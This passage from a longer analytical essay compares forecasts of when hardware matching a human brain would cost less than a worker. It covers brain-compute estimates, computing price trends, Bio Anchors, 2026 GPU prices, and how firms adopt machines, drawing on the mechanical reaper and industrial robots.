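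Moravec checked the figure against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated computing power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured how much Kasparov applied. The larger assumption is that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programs could imitate it as efficiently as they detect edges.

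Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), estimated that functionally imitating human intelligence would require 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which Grace treats as roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Later estimates of this kind are lower. Eric Drexler compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and concluded that less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough.

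At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, AI Impacts' threshold falls to about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar. Nearly all of the 2017 hardware range was already better than that.

#### Copying the brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom instead estimated how much computing it would take to emulate a particular brain, which means simulating its parts closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, they multiplied the number of parts by the operations each part needs per update and the number of updates per second. A simple model, in which neurons only send each other spikes, takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Tracking the electrical state of 10¹⁵ compartments, each a small piece of a neuron, takes about 10²² FLOP/s, and adding the chemistry inside the cells raises that to 10²⁵.

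The 10¹⁸ figure may be a mistake. The roadmap lists 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. A tenfold error would move the date by about four to six years at the growth rates Sandberg and Bostrom used.

An emulation is a poor standard for the firm's decision because simulating a neuron involves many calculations that have nothing to do with the job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running an emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, for up to five hours of thought. At that top speed, an hour of emulated work would cost $4,000 to $16,000, at least 33 times the engineer's $120.

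#### Counting signals

AI Impacts got its estimate of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ by measuring communication instead of arithmetic, which partly addresses Brown's complaint about networks. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* uses the traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark, which measures how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. A brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals per second on average. Multiplying these gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

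AI Impacts converted this to FLOP/s using data from eight supercomputers, which typically managed 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. It didn't investigate whether the brain has a similar ratio. Supercomputer makers had concentrated on fast arithmetic, so the conversion may overestimate how much arithmetic the brain performs.

Converting TEPS to FLOP/s also leaves out the cost of communication. At the 2015 price of TEPS, hardware equal to a brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Converting the same brain to FLOP/s and using Grace's 2015 price gives about $900 to $34,000 an hour, a fifth as much, because that price covers arithmetic but not the links between processors. AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, and at that rate the gap would take about three years to close. On the same trend, the price of a brain's worth of TEPS would fall below $100 an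 hour between about 2022 and 2028.

These estimates leave the price of hardware that matches a human brain very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour, based on estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years, the price would take 46 years to fall from the top of that range to the bottom.

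### How fast computing gets cheaper

The growth rate determines by how many years each of these disagreements moves the date. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several attempts to measure this rate, including those by the economist William Nordhaus, by Sandberg and Bostrom, and by Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser. A separate AI Impacts analysis covers GPUs from about 2011 to 2017.

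| Measurement | Years for a tenfold gain | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1940 to 2001 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Nordhaus, 1980 to 2001 | 3.9 | 12 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s since the 1940s | 7.7 | 23 |
| Rieber and Muehlhauser, 2000 to 2014 | 4 | 12 |
| AI Impacts, GPUs, 2011 to 2017 | 10 to 16 | 30 to 48 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Nordhaus measured a mixture of additions and multiplications, while Rieber and Muehlhauser measured instructions per second. Sandberg and Bostrom found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in instructions but only every 7.7 years in FLOP/s. The growth rate also changed over time, rising in Nordhaus's data from below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to around 80% after 1980.

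The slow figure for GPUs is mostly based on theoretical peak speeds and launch prices. Real programs run below peak speed, but if the shortfall is about the same percentage on every chip, the trend is still right. A separate benchmark of measured GPU performance supports this, with a tenfold gain every 12 years.

Forecasters recognised the slowdown at different times. In 1998 Moravec thought computer performance was doubling every year and saw no sign of the trend weakening. By 2009 he thought that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace, writing in 2015, knew of no evidence for a slowdown and used a rate of tenfold every four years. AI Impacts' 2017 range for growth went as low as 16% a year because of the GPU data, and that low rate produced both the −14 and the 41.

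Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, started with a slow rate in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). The cost of computing halves every four years, which is a tenfold gain every 13 years. But he didn't expect that rate to last once machines could do computer science. In his model, the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, so a community twice as large halves the cost in two years instead of four. Cheaper computing then makes more artificial scientists affordable, and they speed up the improvement again.

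If the yearly budget buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations break down near that point, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth over the 11 years. None of the other forecasts here includes such feedback. Feedback wouldn't change when a machine first costs less than a wage, but it would make every later threshold arrive sooner.

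### The forecasts compared

*Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (Hall, 2006) combines several of these estimates into a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain, with Moravec near the bottom and Kurzweil at the top. Hall then tracks how much computing power $1,000 and $1 million would buy over time. He prefers $1 million because he expected strong AI to appear first in corporate management, where a good decision-maker is worth at least that much.

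The dates in the table are for affordable hardware, and the prices are in the dollars of the time.

| Forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Affordable price | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | None given ($10 million of hardware) | None given | Several hundred thousand dollars by 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Note quoted by Brown, 2002 | 10¹⁴ | $3 million | By 2006 |
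| Eder, 2003 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | $3 million | 2008 to 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 (Hall's calculation) | 2020s |
| Hall, 2006 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | $1 million | About 2003 to 2013 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | $1 million | 2019 to 2044, or 2042 to 2087 |
| Grace, 2015 | 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ | $100 an hour | 2009 to 2055 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ | $2.6 million | 2003 to 2058 |

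Solomonoff expected AI to become cheaper than human intelligence eventually. He never said at what price this would happen, but we can use his figures to estimate when hardware would reach a given price. Starting from $10 million in 1985, it would fall to $1 million in about 1998 and to $1,000 in about 2038. In an afterthought he added that the $10 million might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would make each date 6 to 13 years later. He thought AI first needed a general theory of problem solving, which could take 1 to 50 years, and he considered this a bigger obstacle than hardware.

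On Hall's price curve, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2023. Kurzweil's date for a machine that could pass as human in conversation is six years later, in 2029, but that date also allows for progress in software and brain science.

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two ranges because they used two price trends. Computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. For the model with cell chemistry, switching from the faster trend to the slower one is enough alone to move the date from 2044 to 2087. Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion would bring the dates forward by about 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower one.

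Grace's range of 2027 to 2055, quoted near the start, covers only the three emulation estimates. With Moravec's figure, hardware equivalent to a brain cost about $3 an hour in 2015 and would have become cheaper than a $100-an-hour person in about 2009. With Kurzweil's figure, it cost $1,000 an hour in 2015 and would have become cheaper than that person in about 2019.

### $1,000 or $1 million

Moravec and Hall give different dates mainly because they assume different prices. Moravec wrote that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". Hall, Sandberg and Bostrom, and Grace all used $1 million. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years, a thousandfold difference in price moves the date by 12 years.

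Grace objects that $1,000 is far too low. A machine that costs $1,000 and works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, but could earn at least several hundred times that. Owning the machine involves other expenses, but not enough to account for the difference. The objection seems decisive if the question is when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, since replacing even someone who costs a dollar an hour would justify a price of $6,240 over the same hours.

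Grace's own figure of $1 million is easier to defend, but it depends on longer hours. It assumes three years of work at about $50 an hour, which adds up to $1 million only if the machine works 20,000 hours, or 76% of all the hours in those years. At 40 hours a week, the same machine would be worth $312,000, which would delay the date by about two years at Grace's growth rate.

Grace admits to not understanding Moravec's position well. He may have been thinking about how scarce powerful computers were. The most powerful machines of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars, and scientists needed them for physical simulations that cheaper machines could not run. Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available.

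That is a good argument against using a $20 million supercomputer, but it doesn't show that the price must fall to $1,000. Over three years of continuous use, $20 million comes to about $760 an hour, so a $100-an-hour person would be cheaper even if no scientist wanted the machine. On the same basis, a $1 million machine costs $38 an hour. If scientists would pay more than that for its time, its market price should rise, and the firm would use that higher price in its comparison. Once manufacturers can make the machines in quantity, they can supply both the scientists and the firm.

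Moravec's $1,000 figure can also be read as a guess about when human-level software will exist. His paper's main claim is that AI research has to wait for affordable computing and advances as fast as researchers get access to better hardware. Human-level software might take thousands of researchers many years of experiments, and they could all have a $1,000 machine but not a $1 million one. Read this way, his figure doesn't conflict with Grace's, which is for when a finished machine would pay.

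Robots may be part of the explanation too. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* points out that Moravec was interested in mobile robots, which would have to carry their computers and run them on batteries. A robot also needs a body, so its computer can cost only part of what the whole robot is worth. Office work has no such limit, because the computer can stay in a data centre.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a humanlike computer to be available as a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and as a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. For a firm that wanted to replace a $100-an-hour worker, the relevant date would have fallen between these two, when the price had dropped to a few million dollars or less.

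An engineer's wages justify a price much closer to $1 million than to $1,000 for a machine that can do the same work. At $120 an hour and 1,700 productive hours a year, an engineer costs $612,000 over three years. If the machine can do equally valuable work around the clock, the justified price rises to about $3.2 million. If FLOP per dollar grows tenfold every four years, machines reach the higher price about three years sooner than the lower one.

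Using $1,000 instead would have changed AI Impacts' calculation much more. With its middle values for the brain and for hardware, a price of $1,000 puts the crossing 17 to 67 years after 2017, compared with 3.5 to 14 years for a price of $2.6 million.

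## How the price-per-FLOP forecasts turned out

By 2026 a firm could buy the computing power of a human brain for less than $100 an hour, if the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The year this first became possible ranges from about 2003 to 2026, depending on the estimate of the brain's computing power. AI agents began to do useful engineering work in about 2025.

### The threshold at 2026 prices

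Under AI Impacts' rule, it is worth spending about $2.6 million on hardware that does the work of a $100-an-hour worker and runs continuously for three years. Applying the rule in 2026 requires a current price for computing speed.

The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Nvidia lists its speed as 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speed is 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Buyers paid just under $5.0 million per rack, according to purchase orders described in Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). A dollar therefore bought about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s without sparsity.

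The table gives the hourly cost of one brain's worth of hardware. The first price spreads the cost of the rack over three years, as AI Impacts did. The second is for renting B300 chips, which are of the same generation, at the October 2026 index price of $6.71 an hour in IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025, since updated).

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Cost per hour, bought | Cost per hour, rented | First cheaper than $100 an hour |
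|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $0.01 | $0.03 | 2003 to 2007 |
| 10¹⁴ | $0.11 | $0.27 | 2007 to 2011 |
| 10¹⁵ | $1.06 | $2.70 | 2011 to 2015 |
| 10¹⁶ | $10.60 | $27 | 2017 to 2019 |
| 10¹⁷ | $106 | $268 | About 2026, if bought |
| 10¹⁸ | $1,060 | $2,680 | Not yet |

The earlier dates are extrapolated from two old prices, the $39.7 million for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2002 and Grace's $1,000 an hour for 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2015, assuming that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years. The 2017 date comes from a server of V100 chips. At the server's launch price, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost about $70 an hour, based on figures in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which covers three generations of Nvidia systems.

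The cost in the 10¹⁷ row is too close to $100 an hour to say whether it has crossed that threshold. Data Gravity puts the full cost of a GB300 chip, including installation and data centre space, at $2.56 to $3.84 per hour of use over five years. At that rate, enough chips to match the brain would cost $102 to $154 an hour. Press reports had put the price of the rack at $6 million or more, which would also bring the hourly cost above $100. All of these figures assume peak speed, and every cost in the table would double for a program that ran at half the peak. Using the $120 engineer as the benchmark instead of the $100 worker would move the dates by less than a year.

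#### The choice of number format

Most of the old forecasts didn't specify how precise the brain's arithmetic is, and that precision now matters more than the price of the hardware. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds and notes that AI training typically uses faster, less precise formats.

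At 32 bits, the GB300 rack is thirty times slower than at 16, and hardware for a brain estimated at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost about $317 an hour, still too expensive. At 4 bits, the rack is six times faster than at 16, and hardware for a 10¹⁷ FLOP/s brain would cost about $18 an hour. The table uses 16 bits, which is reasonable because AI models mostly run at 16 bits or fewer, but a forecaster could move the crossing date by a decade or more by changing only the precision.

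The format also affects the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate a tenfold gain takes 5.8 years, longer than Grace assumed but shorter than the 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts found for GPUs. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

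Epoch AI counts speed in low-precision formats. If we count only 16-bit speed without sparsity, the GB300 rack offers about 6.5 times as much per dollar as the 2017 server, a gain of 23% a year. At that rate, hardware for a 10¹⁸ brain would fall below $100 an hour in the late 2030s. At 4 bits and Epoch AI's growth rate, it would fall below that price in about 2028. The next generation, Vera Rubin, may not improve price-performance as much as its speed suggests. Morgan Stanley expects each of its GPUs to cost about $55,000, or 57% more than the current ones, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

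#### The hardware forecasts

Some of the old hardware forecasts were good. Moravec expected 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 in the 2020s. At the GB300's price, that much computing costs about $2,800 at 16 bits and $460 at 4 bits. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ for $1,000, which Hall's price curve dated to about 2023, was much too optimistic. That much computing still costs $278,000 at 16 bits.

AI Impacts' middle values imply that the brain performs about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and that hardware of that speed would cross the cost threshold between 2021 and 2031. Measured by 16-bit speed without sparsity, H100 servers reached the threshold in 2023. The central forecast was therefore right about hardware, but the full range, 2003 to 2058, was so wide that the crossing was likely to fall within it.

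### How well the threshold predicted useful agents

Although there is no exact year in which agents became useful to engineers, 2025 is a reasonable choice because the best time horizons reached several hours that year. A forecaster who put the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would have expected such agents 14 to 18 years too early. An estimate of 10¹⁶ gives a date six to eight years too early, and 10¹⁷ gives one about a year too late. The method could therefore give the right decade only to someone who had already picked an estimate near 10¹⁷, and nobody had a reliable way to choose that over 10¹⁴ or 10²². The arrival of useful agents doesn't confirm the 10¹⁷ estimate, because they don't need that much computing power to run.

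The price of agents is further evidence against the method. METR's records suggest that successful agent runs typically cost about 3% of what a person would. If the cost of running a mind had held AI back, the first useful agents should have cost about as much as a person and then become cheaper. Firms could have afforded to run such agents years earlier if anyone had known how to make them.

In the early 2000s, hardware matching the 10¹⁵ estimate for the brain cost thousands of dollars an hour, so a program that needed that much computing would have been too expensive to replace an engineer, however good it was. The threshold was useful for ruling out such cases, but that is much less informative than predicting when replacement would happen.

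### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the method was wrong from the start. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imagined conversations with Moravec and later forecasters.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly as much as a laptop, but we can't use that comparison to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. Comparing their FLOP/s only seems more sensible because we know less about how a brain computes, or how a future AI will, than about how each uses energy.

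One difference between brains and chips is speed. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has time for only about 100 sequential steps when it recognises something at a glance. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence, and some tasks that take a vast number of parallel operations take far fewer when done in sequence. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that a skilled designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. But the first designers might not be skilled, and their design could need more operations than a brain.

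On this view the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could plot only the first of these. The computing needed falls as knowledge grows, and the computing available rises, so there should eventually be enough, but we can't work out when from an estimate of the brain's computing power.

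Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec replies that even a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about ten years. The arithmetic is roughly right, and the table shows a similar shift between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶. But ten years either way is a large error for a firm deciding whom to hire, and published brain estimates differ by far more than a thousandfold.

#### Hardware as a limit on training

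Computing power still limits what researchers can afford to train and what firms can afford to run, whether or not an AI resembles a brain. The history of language models supports this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80% to 90% of the performance differences among leading models to the amount of computing used to train them. Techniques specific to one company also matter, but their effect is small compared with that of the roughly 5,000-fold growth in training compute at the frontier over the period studied.

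Gains from better algorithms may depend on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from bigger computers. The estimate extrapolates from smaller experiments, so the exact split is uncertain.

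This reply holds for the price of computing but not for the brain estimate. Researchers can measure how performance improves with training compute without knowing anything about neurons. They also can't derive a date from chip prices alone, because companies can spend more. Epoch AI's data imply that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. If chips improved by 49% a year throughout, cheaper hardware explains about a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and larger budgets and longer runs explain most of the rest.

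Hardware explains even less of why the cost of running models fell. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell 5- to 10-fold a year. A 49% improvement in chips would lower that price by only a third.

### From the cost of running a mind to the cost of training one

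Moravec, Grace and AI Impacts asked what it would cost to run a human-level program that somebody had already written. Modern AI programs learn most of their abilities during training, so even if a firm could run a model for $1 an hour, somebody would first have to pay to train it. Unlike the running cost, the training cost can be spread over all the hours the model works. A $1 billion training run adds only $1 to each hour if the model works a billion hours.

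In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast centred on training, known as Bio Anchors (short for "biological anchors"). It estimates when a developer could afford enough total FLOP to train a transformative model, meaning one able to change the world economy.

Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate that total. The lowest is the computing a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The highest is all the computing that animal brains did during evolution. Between them are estimates for training a network about as capable as a brain, which depend on how long the model must work on a task before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Cotra weighted the estimates and projected how fast chips and algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50%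 by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

The lowest anchor proved too low, much as the low brain estimates did. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the largest training runs would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2022, before agents could do much of an engineer's work. In 2026, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $750,000 at the B300's rental price and peak speed, and perhaps two or three times as much in practice.

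Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's later data showed 200%. Her estimate relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that for a transformative model and said she had researched this part of the forecast least.

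Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute, which counts both extra hardware and better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Because the difference compounds, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its central date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

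The retrospective takes this as evidence that the method was sound and one input was wrong. This is partly right, since the scaling of neural networks has driven progress since 2020, as Cotra assumed, and no radically different approach has replaced it. But the revised date of 2030 is still a forecast, so its agreement with what many people now expect doesn't test the model. The biological totals also remain guesses. Keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result, mainly because the very high and very low anchors cancel out, which Yudkowsky could fairly call luck.

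### The $25-an-hour forecast

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders returned to running costs and were much more pessimistic. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, a price that had to cover computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. They calculated this by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps.

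Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the step for running costs a 16% chance. They started from the same 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain that Cotra used and raised it by five orders of magnitude. About three came from research in which reproducing the behaviour of one real neuron took an artificial network of roughly 1,000 units. The other two came from the argument that a neuron computes whether to fire perhaps 100 times a second, even though it fires only once a second. This gave 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at the 2023 price they used.

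They didn't insist that AI would need as much computing as a brain. They spread their estimate evenly from a hundred-thousandth of a brain to 100,000 brains, and combined it with a forecast for hardware:

*cost per hour = FLOP/s needed / FLOP/s rented for $1 an hour*

In 2023, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" put its lowest figure for computing power at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $1 an hour. At that price, a human-level AI that needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would already cost only $25 an hour. The paper gave a 10% chance that AI would need so little computing, and this case accounts for well over half of the 16% chance it gave to costs falling below $25 an hour. The forecast therefore depended far more on how much computing AI would need than on how quickly chips improved.

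#### Assumptions that agents have overtaken

Agents now do hours of software work with far less computing than the central estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open Chinese model, at $1.41 per million tokens on B300 chips at 200 tokens a second. A copy writing continuously at that speed would produce 720,000 tokens an hour for about $1. If the price also applies to the eight tokens the model reads for each one it writes in this test, the cost is about $9 an hour. At Data Gravity's chip costs, $1 to $9 an hour pays for roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of peak 16-bit capacity, at least 10,000 times less than the low end of the brain estimate.

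DeepSeek V4 Pro can't do everything a person can, and none of the chips could reach 200 tokens a second in a more realistic test with long agent sessions. But running costs are no longer the obstacle for the work that agents can do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deserve some credit for writing that if AI reached human cost by 2043, it would almost certainly be because it needed far less computing than a brain, which is what happened for software work.

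Their hardware forecast, that a dollar would buy about 27% more computing each year, has held up better. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is much higher, but the gain from the 2023 H100 server to the GB300 rack was only about 16% a year in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. Renters gained less than buyers might expect because demand pushed up rental prices. In October 2026, a dollar an hour rented only about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of B300 capacity, slightly less than the optimistic figure they used for 2023.

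Agents have also weakened the argument that AI may learn no faster than people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance that it would learn faster. They reasoned that people take 20 to 30 years to master complex jobs, mostly by acting and seeing what happens, and that an AI chef can't learn from a hundred soufflés baked one after another any faster than a human chef can. If AI had to learn that way, they thought, artificial chemists and lawyers might not arrive until 2073. In software, developers avoided this limit by training models on existing text and code, then having them practise on many tasks at once. Within about three years of the essay, agents went from a novelty to handling multi-hour engineering tasks. The limit still applies to skills that need slow practice in the real world.

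#### The untested claim

The forecast covered nearly all work, and agents are still far from that level even on computer-based tasks. The best models fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index and fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The forecast could still come true in the remaining 16 years, but the low cost of running agents on some software work doesn't show that it will.

If we assume that AI will have the algorithms, learn quickly enough and run cheaply enough, setting those three probabilities to 100%, the product rises from 0.4% to about 10%. If AI needs little computing, making enough chips should also be easier than they assumed, and setting that step to 100% as well gives about 23%. The remaining steps are a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots and about a 38% chance of avoiding delays from regulation, caution about AI, war, pandemics and depression. Those two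 figures are their own guesses. Accepting the first four steps for all work goes well beyond the evidence from software, and their method still makes success by 2043 unlikely.

Robots are the largest technical gap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that if robot labour costs $25 an hour, about $8 of that could go towards the robot's body. A robot that works 2,080 hours a year for three years could then cost up to about $50,000, including repairs. It would have to do the physical part of jobs such as nursing and plumbing. An AI agent's success at writing code is little evidence that a robot at that price could do this work.

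## How quickly firms adopt once machines are cheaper

AI agents can do some engineering tasks for a few per cent of what a person costs, yet most American businesses don't use AI. Part of the delay in adoption would occur even if every firm adopted machines as soon as they became cheaper, because that happens at different times for different firms.

### A falling price and many thresholds

Firms pay different wages, have different amounts of work to spread their set-up costs over, and do different mixes of tasks, so each has its own deployment threshold. If every firm follows the cost comparison,

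*share of firms adopting = share of firms whose threshold is at or above the machine's price*

Suppose firms' thresholds for some task follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of $100 and about two-thirds of firms between $25 and $400. The machine's price starts at $1,600 and halves every year.

| Year | Machine's price | Share of firms adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,600 | 2% |
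| 2 | $400 | 16% |
| 4 | $100 | 50% |
| 6 | $25 | 84% |
| 8 | $6.25 | 98% |

The price falls at a constant rate, but adoption follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as the price passes the thresholds of typical firms, and slows when only unusual firms are left. A faster fall in price makes the curve steeper. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found for fixed test scores, adoption would go from 2% to 96% in two years.

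An S-shaped adoption curve is weak evidence for this model, because imitation can also produce one. A better test is whether the firms with the most to save adopt first.

### The mechanical reaper

Economic historians have argued about such a test since the 1960s. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick demonstrated their reapers, horse-drawn machines for cutting grain, in 1833 and 1834, but American farmers didn't buy many until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation was that the Crimean War had raised wheat prices. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) describes the economist Paul David's alternative explanation, that most farms had been too small for a reaper to pay.

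The smallest farm that should buy one is

*threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / labour cost saved per acre*

A $150 reaper that lasts ten years costs about $20.40 a year at 6% interest. If it saves 44 cents of labour per acre, a farmer needs 46 acres of grain to cover that cost. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a study of reaper sales in the eastern states, gives this as David's threshold for the start of the 1850s. The average farm grew 21 acres less than that. Over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres, as farms became larger and railway building raised wages relative to reaper prices.

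Suppose grain acreages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 acres. Then 8% of farms were large enough to buy a reaper when the threshold was 21 acres above the average, and 37% were when it was 5 acres above.

David compared the threshold only with the average farm. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, used the distribution of farm sizes in Ontario to predict how many reapers farmers would own, and the predictions followed the actual path of adoption. Pomfret also identified a "critical region" in which small changes in wages or farm size have a large effect on adoption. In the example, with an average of 25 acres, lowering the threshold from 65 acres to 55 adds only 2% of farms to the adopters, while lowering it from 35 to 25 adds another 25%.

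Pomfret and David disagreed about what had moved the threshold. David emphasised wages and machine prices, but Pomfret found that both mattered least in Ontario, larger farms mattered more, and improvements to the reaper mattered most. A self-raking reaper, for example, needed one operator instead of two.

#### Farmers who shared

David's calculation assumes that each farmer buys a reaper alone and uses it only on his own farm. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, checked McCormick's sales ledgers and found that farmers bought 24% of the sampled reapers jointly in 1854 and 23% in 1859. Other farmers hired out their machines or cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. According to the manufacturer's advertising, one owner in 1861 had used a machine on about fifteen other farms.

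Two neighbours with 25 acres each could share a reaper and pass a 46-acre threshold that neither could pass alone. A farmer with ten acres could hire one for 50 to 75 cents an acre instead of buying it. A reaper still has to cut 46 acres to pay for itself, but those acres can be spread across several farms, so the threshold is a much weaker guide to which farms will use one.

Sharing had limits, because neighbours' grain ripens at about the same time. Pomfret estimates that a reaper could cut around 110 acres a year, enough for four average farms in the example. He also found no evidence of sharing in Ontario and thought the layout of farms there made the machines difficult to move. Olmstead's ledgers are good evidence that many American farmers did share, so David's model probably fits Ontario better than the Midwest, which it was meant to explain.

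A firm that buys AI by the token doesn't need enough work to keep a machine in steady use, much like a farmer who rents a reaper instead of buying one.

### Industrial robots and the 15% rule

Forecasters rarely state how much cheaper a machine has to be before firms switch. One exception is a 2015 Boston Consulting Group paper, *How Robots Will Redefine Competitiveness*, in which Zinser, Rose and Sirkin assumed that companies step up their investment in robots once human labour costs 15% more than robot labour. At that point the robot is about 13% cheaper. A firm applying this rule to the $480 task would want the agent's full cost to be at most $417. After spending $120 on instructions, checking and set-up, it would pay up to $297 for inference, compared with $360 if it only needed the agent to match the engineer's cost.

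Zinser and colleagues expected many industries to reach that point within a decade and forecast a sharp rise in the number of robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, tracks that number and reports the actual figures in its *Press Releases* (2026).

| | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 1.4 million | Over 4 million | 5 million |
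| Robots installed per year | About 200,000 | Over 500,000 | Over 600,000 |

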